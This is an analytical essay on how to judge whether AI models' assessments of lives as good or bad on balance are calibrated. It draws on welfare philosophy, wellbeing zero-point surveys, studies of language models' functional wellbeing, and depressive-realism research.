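# Calibration of AI judgments about whether lives are good or bad on balance

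## What it means to judge a life good or bad, and to be right about it

People consult AI language models about decisions that depend partly on how good or bad a life is for the one living it, whether that is a patient, a disabled person, an animal, or the user. The model may state a judgment about that life or only imply one in its recommendation. Either way, the judgment can be too bleak or too rosy, and anyone who relies on it has reason to ask in which direction it errs and by how much. These are questions about calibration, the agreement between judgments and outcomes.

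In an invented case, a hospital team asks a model whether to continue tube-feeding a woman with severe brain damage who cannot speak. Her notes record episodes of pain, long stretches without any response, and some evenings when she grew calm when music was playing. The model replies that her life is mostly suffering and that the team should consider stopping. This reply makes claims about what she feels and about how the good and the bad add up, and it also gives advice. Any one of these could be wrong even if the others were right.

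In 2011, an English court had to break such a judgment into its parts. The patient, called M, had suffered a brain injury eight years earlier and was in a minimally conscious state, only intermittently aware of herself and her surroundings. Her family wanted doctors to withdraw artificial feeding. *United state of mind*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that they argued her experiences were predominantly negative. The two medical experts agreed that she was minimally conscious and unlikely to improve. But according to *What is a life worth living?* (Sokol, 2011), one could find nothing in her life that gave her pleasure, while the other thought that some things did.

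The judge refused the family's request. According to the case summary in 39 Essex Chambers' *W v M* (2011), he accepted that M felt pain and discomfort but found that she also had some positive experiences, which a programme of stimulation might extend. But he gave the greatest weight to the preservation of life, which is separate from how M's days felt to her, so the ruling leaves open whether her life was good on balance. The Official Solicitor, who represented M, had argued that the court should not weigh her life at all, because doing so would mean passing a value judgment on another person's quality of life. Refusing to weigh it would also have decided the case, in favour of continued feeding.

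### Valence and lifetime welfare

Valence is how good or bad an experience, or a life, is for the one who has it. In *Valence*, Barlassina describes the valence of a single experience as whether it feels pleasant or unpleasant, so fear and toothache have negative valence, elation has positive valence, and the sight of a pen on a desk normally has none.

Lifetime welfare is how well a whole life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from welfare at a particular time, since a life can be good overall and still contain terrible years. Welfare can also be negative, as it is for someone in permanent agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all.

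Judging a life by adding up its pleasures and pains requires assuming that they lie on a common scale. Carruthers argues in *Valence and Value* (2017) that they do, because valence is a single kind of thing shared by pains, pleasures, emotions and moods. Order may also matter. Some philosophers hold that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same total that gets worse. Anyone who simply tallies the good and bad entries in a patient's notes is assuming that the entries share a scale and that their order doesn't matter.

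Theories of welfare also differ on what counts toward it. Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

These theories can disagree about M, who had been very independent and had said that she did not want to end up in a care home. A hedonist would look at her pain and at her apparent pleasure in music and massage. A desire theorist who counts desires across the whole life would add that she was living the life she had wanted to avoid. Two judges could therefore agree on every fact, make no mistake, and still give different verdicts, so a disagreement between a model and a person is not yet evidence that the model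 is wrong.

A life's value has a sign and an amount. The sign is positive if the life's good outweighs its bad for the one who lives it, and negative if the bad outweighs the good. The amount is the distance from neutral. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, compares groups whose members all have lives worth living, but with far higher welfare in one group than in another. Both sign and amount depend on a zero point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad on balance. *Better than Nothing*, a paper on defining the valence of a life, notes that comparing total welfare between populations of different sizes is meaningless without a zero point, though what makes a life neutral is disputed.

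"Mostly suffering" is ambiguous. It might mean that most of the woman's waking hours are unpleasant, that the bad in her life outweighs the good, or that her life is very bad. If most of her hours are slightly uncomfortable and a few are delightful, the first reading could be true and the other two false.

### Calibration, offset, compression and noise

Calibration is easiest to see with probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10 per cent have or develop the condition. Similarly, a judge of lives is calibrated if the lives the judge rates 7 have an average true value of 7, and likewise for every other rating. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) develops the general theory for numerical predictions and informally describes a calibrated prediction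 as one a user can take at face value.

A judge who ranks lives correctly could still put a great many of them on the wrong side of zero, judging good lives bad or bad lives good. A similar problem arises in predicting heart disease. Van Calster and colleagues describe two formulas that researchers compared on two million British patients. The two were almost equally good at telling higher-risk people from lower-risk ones, but one overestimated risk. If treatment started at an estimated risk of 20 per cent, the calibrated formula would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the one that overestimated risk would select 206.

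A simple equation separates the ways in which ratings go wrong:

rating = a + b × welfare + error

Here *a* is the average rating that a life of zero welfare would get, and *b* is how far the rating rises when welfare rises by one point. The error term is the remaining scatter, which averages zero. A perfect judge has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and no error. Suppose welfare runs from −10 to +10 and three invented people, Anna, Ben and Clara, have true welfare of −4, +2 and +8.

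| | True welfare | Offset (a = −3, b = 1) | Compression towards 0 (a = 0, b = 0.5) | Compression towards +2 (a = 1.5, b = 0.25) | Noise (one round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −4 | −7 | −2 | +0.5 | −3 |
| Ben | +2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Clara | +8 | +5 | +4 | +3.5 | +10 |

An offset moves all ratings up or down by the same amount. Here every rating drops by three points. The order of the three lives and the gaps between them stay the same, but Ben's life is now rated bad on balance. An offset changes the sign only of ratings near the zero point.

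Compression pulls ratings towards the middle, so that lives look more alike than they are. If the middle is zero, every sign stays correct and only the amounts are wrong, but if it is anywhere else, signs can flip. In the fifth column, the judge pulls every rating towards +2, the average welfare of the three people, and rates Anna's bad life as slightly good. The average rating is still +2, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the error.

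Offset and compression are both forms of skew, which is systematic error with a direction. Compression makes bad lives look better than they are and good lives look worse, so the direction of its error depends on the life. Noise has no such pattern. It also flips Ben's sign in the table, but another round of judgments might flip it back. Averaging many answers to the same question reduces noise that varies from one answer to the next, but it doesn't change *a* or *b*.

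Ratings can be compressed and still calibrated, because *b* describes how ratings depend on true welfare, whereas calibration depends on the average true welfare of the lives given each rating. (Medical statisticians usually fit their line in the second direction, from estimate to truth, so for them a slope above 1 is a sign that estimates are too moderate.) For example, a judge who knows only that Anna, Ben and Clara average +2, and rates each of them +2, has *b* = 0, the most extreme compression possible. This judge is still calibrated, because the lives rated +2 do average +2.

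In general, a calibrated judge's *b* equals the variance of the ratings divided by the variance of true welfare, and it reaches 1 only if the judge has complete information. Some compression is therefore expected from a calibrated judge whose information is incomplete. It becomes a fault when the ratings vary less than the judge's information warrants, or when a doctor reads a near-average rating as a finding about a particular patient. Gneiting and Resin separate the two problems by writing the average squared error as miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the predictions tell cases apart), plus the uncertainty in the outcomes. In their example, two forecasts of butterfly numbers are both reliable, but one is far better at telling large populations from small ones.

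### What to check a judgment against

No hospital has data like the table's column of true welfare. Testers need something else to check the judgment against, and every candidate measure relies on an assumption.

- A person's own report, such as an answer to "How satisfied are you with your life?", assumes that people know how their lives are going and use the scale in roughly the same way.
- Moment-by-moment ratings, which people give at intervals through the day and a researcher then adds up, assume that a life is worth the sum of how its moments feel. That comes close to assuming hedonism.
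- Choices assume that people pick what is better for them and know enough about the options.
- Doing without a yardstick leaves only a search for contradictions among the judge's own answers, on the assumption that a patterned contradiction reveals a bias. It cannot show which answer is nearer the truth.

Economists came to favour choices as a guide to well-being because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the weakness of this approach with an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He may choose to stay in the monastery when he could become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either life, so his choice is weak evidence of which would be best for him.

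Researchers also use choices to study the states of language models themselves. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) intervened on models' internal activity and measured what the models then chose. They distrusted direct questions because a model's answer could reflect introspection, superficial pattern-matching or a script from its training.

The woman in the opening case can supply none of the first three yardsticks. A relative could guess what she would have chosen. Medical ethics calls this standard substituted judgment and distinguishes it from her best interests, meaning her overall well-being. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite evidence that such guesses are often inaccurate. They review proposals to have AI do the guessing, but as of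 early 2025 they knew of no working prototype for clinical use. Even a perfect guess would reveal only her preference, which determines the value of her life only on some versions of the desire theory. The remaining option is to test the judge on people who can answer, and then argue that any skew found there also applies to its judgments of people who cannot.

### How a language model comes to have a judgment

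A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values. In pretraining, developers adjust these values to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it on examples of good answers, then on comparisons between answers, so that it produces more of the kind that people or other models rated higher. Either stage could skew the model's judgments about lives. For instance, writing about illness may be gloomier than the lives of ill people, and the people who compare answers may prefer cheerful ones. Where developers release both the base model and the assistant, researchers can ask both the same questions to see what post-training changed.

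Activation steering is a more direct intervention, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs and observe how the output changes. Berg and Kaiser fed models short passages expressing states such as contentment or dread, and averaged the internal activity separately for the positive and negative passages. Their pattern was the difference between the two averages, with patterns common in neutral text removed. Adding it made the models' writing more positive, and subtracting it made the writing more negative.

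### Evidence from nearby tasks

Researchers have rarely asked a model whether a life is good on balance and then checked the answer. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that partly resemble this one, and how much of it applies here depends on the differences.

The first such task is estimating probabilities. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100, and the score is their sum minus 100. A model that gives an exam candidate a 65 per cent chance of passing and a 45 per cent chance of not passing scores +10. Fourteen models had positive scores, which the paper calls optimistic, and two had negative ones. But a model that answered 45 for passing and 65 for not passing would also score +10, so the total doesn't distinguish optimism from a habit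 of overrating whatever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama therefore also break the score into its success and failure parts. Even a model that does overestimate the chance of success might not be overly optimistic when judging an existing life, whose facts are already known.

Moral ratings are less closely related to judgments about whether a life is good. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had seven models rate how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 7, with and without a mention of the narrator's emotion. For example, the narrator bought a puppy from a breeder, either with no emotion mentioned or while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". In the most sensitive model, positive emotions raised ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15, whereas human raters showed no such systematic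 shift. If the emotion has no bearing on whether the act is right, the models' shift looks like bias. But a similar shift would often be correct when judging a life, since a person's joy is evidence that the life contains some good.

Predicted life satisfaction is the closest of the three, because it concerns a whole life and the predictions can be checked against people's own reports. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries and compared the predictions with what those people had reported about their own lives. The predictions were clearly compressed. After adjustment for income, health and other personal circumstances, real differences between countries ran from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly kept them within half a point either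 way, even though the prompts named the country. The survey scale also has no point at which a life stops being good on balance, so a model could match every answer and still be wrong about whether a life is good or bad.

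## Where the line between a good life and a bad one is drawn

A life-satisfaction score of 4 out of 10 could describe a good life or a bad one, depending on which score counts as neutral. The zero point on a temperature scale is a convention, so the same morning can be −5 in Celsius and 23 in Fahrenheit. The zero point for a life is supposed to mark a real boundary between good and bad lives, but a survey score doesn't show where that boundary is.

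Utility functions have the same gap. A utility function gives each option a number, so that a person prefers the option with the higher number. Suppose an elderly man's utilities are 7 for living at home, 5 for a care home and 4 for staying in hospital. Subtract 10 from each and they become −3, −5 and −6, and he still prefers home to the care home and the care home to hospital. His choices under risk don't change either. An even chance of home or hospital has an expected utility of 5.5, which beats the care home's 5, and after the subtraction it is −4.5 against −5. In general, if outcomes have probabilities *p* and utilities *u*, adding a constant *c* to every utility gives

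Σ p(u + c) = Σ pu + c

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every option gains the same *c*, so no choice changes. A researcher who watched this man choose among ways of living could rank them, and even measure the gaps between them, without learning whether any of them was good for him.

The zero point matters when the options contain different numbers of years of life. Wellbeing economists measure benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point gain on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) gives the example of someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. If the zero point is 5, saving that person's life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs. If it is 2, saving their life is worth 150.

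The choice of zero point can also reverse which of two options appears to do more good. *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* (Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues, 2023) compares raising the wellbeing of 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year with giving 100 people at 6 an extra year of life. The improvement is worth 200 WELLBYs wherever the zero point lies. The extra year is worth 600 WELLBYs if the zero point is 0, but only 100 if it is 5.

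### Asking people where the line is

The midpoint of the scale is the obvious place to draw the line. In a pilot survey for the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research organisation, Samuelsson and colleagues asked 128 people in the UK where they would place themselves if they were exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied with life. The average answer was 5.30, and 69.5 per cent chose exactly 5, though some may have picked it because it looked like the expected answer.

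A zero point of 5 implies that extending life would be bad for the many people around the world who report less than 5. Setting it at 0 avoids this problem, but then even a life of constant agony could not count as bad, because the scale has no scores below 0. A number in between avoids both problems, but Dupret and Plant point out that no theory supports it.

Samuelsson and colleagues also asked 79 of the same respondents directly when life would stop being worth living, telling them to ignore any effects of their lives on others. The average answer was 1.26, and 48.1 per cent chose 0. So people would call themselves dissatisfied with a life rated between about 1 and about 5, but would still call it worth living.

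Whether that is a contradiction depends on what the respondents had in mind. Someone who cares mainly about happiness, and expects to be fairly happy even when dissatisfied, can give both answers consistently. But a respondent might also have imagined a bad spell that would pass, or felt that it is wrong to call anyone's life not worth living, and in either case 1.26 would be too low. Samuelsson and colleagues remain unsure whether it is a valid estimate. (Whether people rate their own lives too favourably in the first place is a separate problem.)

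Other surveys have widened the range. Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates, some of them converted from scales of 0 to 100:

| What researchers asked for | Average zero point (0 to 10) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Score at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya |
| Score at which life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK |
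| Choices between policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Choices between policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK |
| Score at which they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK |
| Balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128, UK |
| Lowest acceptable score for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably UK |

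The unweighted average is 2.82, or 2.58 when larger surveys count for more. Neither is a good estimate of a single quantity, because the questions differ. The second figure also mostly reflects the survey in Brazil, China and the UK, whose two rows account for almost nine-tenths of the weight. Questions that mention death mostly produce low answers, and questions about balance or acceptability produce high ones. A language model that has read about all of these surveys could draw the line at any of these answers, depending on how a user phrases the question.

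### Trading years and risking death

Health economists infer the value of a health state from the trade-offs people would accept, rather than asking for a score. In a time trade-off, a respondent imagines ten years in some state, such as constant back pain, and decides how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is six, the state is worth 0.6 on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

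Some states seem worse than death, and the basic procedure can't measure them, because nobody can accept fewer than zero healthy years. One solution is to add ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If a respondent judges these twenty years equal to seven healthy years followed by death, they would give up three healthy years to avoid the bad state, so its value is (7 − 10) / 10 = −0.3.

The most widely cited zero point for life satisfaction comes from a 2018 study by Peasgood and colleagues, which used time trade-offs with 75 people in the UK. It found that, on average, they would prefer not to exist below a satisfaction of about 2 out of 10. The UK Treasury's guidance on valuing wellbeing cites this figure. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it because the sample was small, the paper is not publicly available, and trading years is an indirect way to find a point on a wellbeing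 scale.

A time trade-off also picks up attitudes that have little to do with how a state feels. A woman who cares less about distant years than near ones will give them up more readily, which makes the state she is judging look worse. If her faith forbids her to trade away any life, her answers will make every state look as good as full health. Treating death as the zero point is also an assumption. Schneider (2020) argues that the practice is almost universal in health economics but lacks a sound theoretical basis.

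Gambles can replace years. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to choose between a certain way of living and a treatment that would probably lead to a better one but might lead to a worse one, or to death. If a person is indifferent when the chance of the bad outcome is *p*, then

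U(certain) = p × U(worse) + (1 − p) × U(better)

and a chain of such choices places all the ways of living on one scale. Cooper and colleagues note that the scale's location is arbitrary. They set death at 0 and the best of their five described lives at 1. The design also ranked death below even the worst of the five, that of a person who is physically unable to work, always lonely and often short of money. Respondents gave this life a median satisfaction of 2, right on Peasgood's line, but no answer to the gambles could have revealed that anyone thought it worse than death.

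Some respondents, asked to choose a policy for a whole society, rejected even a one-in-a-million risk of death. Taken literally, their answers imply that being alive is immeasurably more valuable than any difference between a wonderful life and a wretched one. More likely, the answers reflect a principle about imposing death on people, or the difficulty of thinking about such small odds.

Both methods value the time a person has left, not the whole life. These values can differ sharply, as they do for a woman dying painfully at 90 after a very good life. The remaining time is usually what matters for a decision about treatment. An AI model asked about her "life" has to work out whether the user means the time she has left or her whole life.

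### Adding up moments

A different approach draws the line using people's feelings. Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019) distinguishes how people feel at a particular time from how they judge their lives on reflection. Single moments have a fairly natural zero, since most people can recognise a state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A researcher can weight each moment's rating by its duration and add the results, and the life is good on balance if the total is above zero.

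With this procedure, small rating errors can reverse the judgment. Suppose a man spends twelve waking hours at +1 and four at −2, for a daily total of +4. If he rates every moment half a point too low, the total falls by 8, to −4, and a mildly good day is judged mildly bad. The procedure also assumes a common scale, which requires deciding how many hours of mild contentment make up for an hour of severe pain.

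Dupret and Plant suggest that hedonists put the zero point at 5 on a happiness scale, if 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. Someone who equates welfare with life satisfaction has more room to let people choose their own zero point. The zero point may therefore differ between scales. People who put it at 2 for satisfaction might be estimating that a life that unsatisfying would be about neutral in happiness. If so, the low zero point in surveys and the midpoint on the happiness scale could both be right.

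### The wish to go on living

One alternative to using scales is to ask whether the person wants to go on living. This has the advantage of letting people count whatever matters to them, and observers can look for something like this desire in animals, which struggle to escape from danger.

Natural selection favours creatures that live long enough to reproduce, whether or not they enjoy their lives. It could have given them a strong wish to live even if most of their lives contain more bad than good. The wish would then be weak evidence that a life is good, since creatures with bad lives would have it too. A desire theorist could reply that fulfilling a strong wish to live itself makes a life better. That reply fails for a hedonist, who judges a life only by its balance of good and bad feelings, which is separate from the wish to live.

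The evolutionary argument shows that the wish to live is weak evidence that a life is good, but not that any particular life is bad. Losing the wish is more informative because the wish is so common, although depression can also remove it. People also care about others, so a father in constant pain may want to stay alive for his children, and a soldier with an excellent life may be willing to die for his comrades.

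### How far the line moves the count

Suppose life satisfaction in some population follows a normal curve with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the scores are accurate. If the zero point is 2, it lies two standard deviations below the mean, and 2.3 per cent of lives are bad. If the zero point is 5, it lies half a standard deviation below the mean, and 31 per cent are bad. The lowest and highest estimates in the table above, 0.56 and 6.05, would make 0.3 per cent and 51 per cent of lives bad.

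A judge who rates every life one point too low has an offset of *a* = −1 in the earlier equation, with *b* = 1. The judge's ratings have a mean of 5, so the judge calls 6.7 per cent of lives bad if the zero point is 2, and 50 per cent if it is 5. A judge who compresses the ratings, moving each one halfway towards the average of 6, calls too few lives bad.

| Zero point | Lives that are bad | Called bad by a judge one point too low | Called bad by a judge who halves each distance from 6 |
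|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 31% | 50% | 16% |

The pessimistic judge wrongly calls about 19 in every 100 lives bad when the zero point is 5, and about 4 when it is 2. But its "bad" verdicts are less reliable when the zero point is 2, because truly bad lives are then so rare that even a few mistakes outnumber them. About two-thirds of the lives it calls bad are actually good, compared with 38 per cent when the zero point is 5. The compressing judge misses nearly all of the truly bad lives when the zero point is 2. This is a worry for AI models because Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models' predictions of life satisfaction were strongly compressed.

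A tester who sees only a judge's verdicts can't tell whether the judge rates all lives too low or too high, or draws the line in a different place. A judge who rates every life one point too low and draws the line at 2 gives the same verdicts as an accurate judge who draws it at 3. The first judge is wrong about how well people's lives are going, while the second may have a more demanding view of what makes a life good. To tell them apart, the tester has to ask for the rating and the line separately.

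### A zero point for language models' own experiences

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, reports a different kind of zero point, which separates experiences that are good for a language model from those that are bad for it. Richard Ren and colleagues studied what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that models behave as though some experiences are good or bad for them. They take no position on whether models feel anything.

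Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the procedure in detail. The team generated transcripts of conversations between users and assistants, from clerical chores to abuse and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). They gave a model two transcripts at a time, labelled as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". Across text, images and audio, they tested 56 models. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which each experience has an average utility μ and a spread σ. In its standard form, the probability of choosing A over B is

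P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Only the difference between the averages appears, so adding a constant to every μ changes nothing. However many pairs a model compares, the answers can't reveal which experiences are good.

The zero therefore had to come from something beyond the pairwise choices, and Williams reports that the team used a separate technique to locate it. Bundles of experiences illustrate how this can be done in principle. Suppose that the utility of having both A and B is the sum of their separate utilities:

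U(A and B) = U(A) + U(B)

Adding a constant *c* to every utility now adds *c* to the left side and 2*c* to the right, so the equation can hold for only one choice of zero. An experience that makes a bundle less attractive falls below that zero. This assumes that the utilities of experiences add up, which fails if a second compliment matters less than the first. Ren's team had models compare bundles, and the results suggested that the distances between utilities were meaningful as well as their order.

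On the Center for AI Safety's published scale, positive personal reflection scores +2.30, coding +0.70, legal tasks +0.13, nonsensical input −0.04, tedious tasks −0.33 and jailbreak attempts −1.63. Ten of the 18 listed categories are negative. If the true zero were 0.4 lower, only five would be negative, though the order of the categories would be the same. The centre's ranking of models by happiness also depends on where zero is placed, because it uses the share of conversations that are not confidently negative. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that smaller models came out happier than larger ones in every family tested. An error in one model's zero could change its place in the ranking even if its preferences were measured perfectly.

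The team also asked models to rate each experience from 1 to 7, with 4 labelled as neither happy nor unhappy. Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities from paired choices, and the agreement was stronger in more capable models. This supports the ordering of experiences but not the placement of the zero, because adding the same amount to every utility leaves the correlation unchanged. A better check of the zero would be whether experiences rated 4 have utilities near it.

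Finally, the team gave models a tool for ending conversations. Models were more likely to use it in conversations with lower utility, though the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Locating a zero would require finding the point at which a model starts to prefer stopping to continuing, and a tendency to stop more often as utility falls doesn't identify that point. Williams also suggests that models may have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this could explain both the stopping and the reports of sadness. Training could have shaped a model's willingness to continue much as evolution may have shaped an animal's wish to live.

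It is also unclear whose state the answers describe. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that a model's apparent feelings might be its own or might belong to the helpful assistant character it plays. The centre's zero point may mark where that character would stop being content.

### Using the method for other lives

A tester could adapt this procedure to find where a model draws the line for people and animals. The tester would describe two lives, ask which is better for the person or animal living it, and fit utilities to many such answers. To find the zero point, the tester could describe a life and ask whether adding a month of a certain kind would make it better or worse for the one living it. For the woman with severe brain damage in the opening case, this would separate the model's view of how good her days are from its view of how good a day has to be to make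 a life better.

One of Williams's main objections is that the experiments may detect a model's beliefs about valence instead of valence itself. Thinking that a friend is upset, for example, is different from being upset. This is a serious problem for a study of the model's own welfare, but it would not be one for a study of its judgments about other lives, because those beliefs are what the tester wants to measure.

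The adapted method would need the model's answers to be consistent with one another, and the evidence on this is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about outcomes in the world, including outcomes for animals and countries, and predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Those choices reflected the models' own preferences, whereas *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concerns models' estimates of what another person wants, which is closer to judging someone else's life. It found that a model's answers about flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms could not all come from one utility function measured in dollars.

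Lives may be harder to judge consistently than hotel rooms. If a model's answers about lives also change with the type of question, the model has several zero points, as the people in the surveys seem to. Even perfectly consistent answers would show only where the model draws the line, not whether it is right about how the woman's days feel to her.

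## Whether pessimistic judgments are more accurate

Suppose two models apply the same standard for how good a day has to be to make a life better, but one rates the woman's days lower. One reason to trust the lower rating would be that cheerful judges overlook unpleasant facts. Psychologists have studied a version of this idea called depressive realism, the hypothesis that depressed people judge some things more accurately than others do. If it held for judgments about lives, a low rating would be a sign of a good judge, and most people's ratings would probably be too high. But most of the evidence concerns smaller matters, such as whether a button controls a light.

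### The button and the light

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson reported the first experiments in 1979, in *Judgment of contingency in depressed and nondepressed students*. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, they wanted to test the theory that depressed people underestimate their influence on the world. They recruited 288 undergraduates, half of them depressed according to a symptom questionnaire. A score of 10 out of 63 was enough to count as depressed, so most of the depressed students were mildly depressed.

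Bujold, Henry and colleagues (2018), in *Les jugements de contingence chez les individus dépressifs et non dépressifs*, describe a typical session. On each of 40 three-second trials, a student chose whether to press a button, and then a green light either came on or stayed off. At the end, the student estimated how much control they had had over the light, from 0 to 100 per cent. The experimenters knew the right answer, because they had set it:

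true control = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light follows 75 per cent of presses and 25 per cent of the trials without a press, true control is 50 per cent. If it follows 75 per cent of both, true control is zero, although the student sees the light come on after most presses.

In the first experiment, students had 25, 50 or 75 per cent control over whether a light came on, and both the depressed and non-depressed students judged their control fairly well. In the second, they had no control, and the non-depressed students overestimated it if the light came on often. In the third, they again had no control, and the non-depressed students overestimated it when the light won them money. In the fourth, they had 50 per cent control, and the non-depressed students underestimated it when the light cost them money. The depressed students' estimates were close to the truth throughout.

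In the fourth experiment, the more accurate students gave the higher answer, so the original finding was not that lower answers are more accurate. The non-depressed students seemed to take too much credit for good outcomes and too little responsibility for bad ones, which is different from rating everything too high.

There are also explanations that don't involve realism. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* considers how often people press the button. Suppose the light comes on in 75 per cent of trials whatever anyone does. A student who presses in 36 of 40 trials sees the light follow 27 of those presses, and has only four trials to learn what happens without a press. A student who presses in 20 trials sees 15 lights with a press and 15 without, and can easily tell that the button does nothing. If depressed students press less, they may judge better because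 they have better evidence, and a cheerful student who pressed as little might do just as well.

The waiting time between trials matters too. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Msetfi and colleagues in which the effect appeared only when the wait was long and the light came on often. During the wait nobody can press the button and the light never comes on, so a student might reasonably count it as further evidence of what happens without a press. If the waiting adds 20 occasions with no press and no light for the student with 20 presses and 20 trials without one, the light follows 15 of 40 occasions without a press, or 37.5 per cent, and true control becomes 75 − 37.5 = 37.5 per cent. Counted this way, a student who reports some control is right, and one who reports none has ignored the waiting time.

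### How a low habitual answer can pass for realism

Even with an agreed standard, a test can favour a judge who ignores the facts. Suppose Dora always answers "20 per cent control", whatever the light does. Emil answers 30 plus 0.6 times the true percentage, so his answers rise with true control but are too high when it is low.

| True control | Dora's answer | Dora's error | Emil's answer | Emil's error |
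|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 points | 30% | 30 points |
| 25% | 20% | 5 points | 45% | 20 points |
| 50% | 20% | 30 points | 60% | 10 points |
| 75% | 20% | 55 points | 75% | 0 points |

An experimenter who used only the first two tasks would find an average error of 12.5 points for Dora and 25 for Emil, and might conclude that Dora was the realist. Over all four tasks, her average error is 27.5 points and his is 15. In the earlier equation for ratings, Dora's *b* is 0, so her answers carry no information about how much control anyone has.

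Researchers have mostly used tasks that suit Dora. Bujold and colleagues pooled 16 studies with 1,167 participants and 132 comparisons between depressed and non-depressed groups. Participants actually had no control in 62 of these comparisons, and had 75 or 100 per cent control in only seven. Overall, depressed participants were more accurate by 0.14 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.8 as a large one. If accuracy scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen depressed participant would be more accurate than a randomly chosen non-depressed one about 54 times in 100.

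The gap in accuracy depended on how much control participants actually had. Depressed participants were more accurate by 0.22 when they had no control, by 0.32 at 20 or 25 per cent control, and by 0.13 at 40 to 60 per cent. At 75 or 100 per cent, they were less accurate by 0.30. The last figure comes from few comparisons and is compatible with no difference, but it is significantly lower than the figure for tasks without control.

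This is roughly what would happen if some depressed participants tended to give low answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dora would also do badly at 50 per cent control, where depressed participants were still slightly more accurate. Alloy and Abramson's depressed students also judged 75 per cent control well, which nobody could do by always answering 20. But results from low-control tasks alone cannot distinguish a realist from someone like Dora. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, for example, people with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.9 on average when the correct rating was zero, while people with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The second group was more accurate, but so would be anyone who answered "none" out of habit.

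### What larger reviews found

Moore and Fresco's 2012 meta-analysis covered many kinds of judgment besides control, in 75 studies with 7,305 participants. The LessWrong review *Moderately more than you wanted to know* quotes its results. Depressed people had an overall advantage of 0.07 standard deviations, half of what Bujold and colleagues found for control and similar judgments. Both groups were positively biased, by 0.14 for depressed people and 0.29 for the others.

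On average, then, depressed people were still too positive, but less so than people who were not depressed. This could happen if they gave lower answers in general, without understanding the facts any better. If most people overestimate something by 15 points, someone who always answers 10 points lower than they do will be only 5 points too high. On a question that most people get right, that person will be 10 points too low.

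The size of the advantage also depended on the method. Studies that measured depression by questionnaire were more likely to find realism than studies that used structured interviews. The advantage was 0.15 in studies with no objective standard to check judgments against, and only 0.03 in studies that had one, so the evidence for depressive realism is weakest where researchers could best check it. This makes the hypothesis harder to apply to lives, because the value of a life has no agreed objective standard.

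A newer and larger meta-analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment* (Yeung, Lam and Chan, 2026), pooled 151 samples with 33,043 participants and found instead that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall, by 0.09. Realism was more likely in tasks that were complex, concerned the judge personally, or asked about control. Distortion was more likely in severe clinical depression, and in tasks that were simple, concerned someone else, or involved ambiguous social information. Distortion was also more common in studies that did not mention depressive realism. One possible reason is that researchers interested in the hypothesis choose tasks that favour it, or are more willing to publish results that support it.

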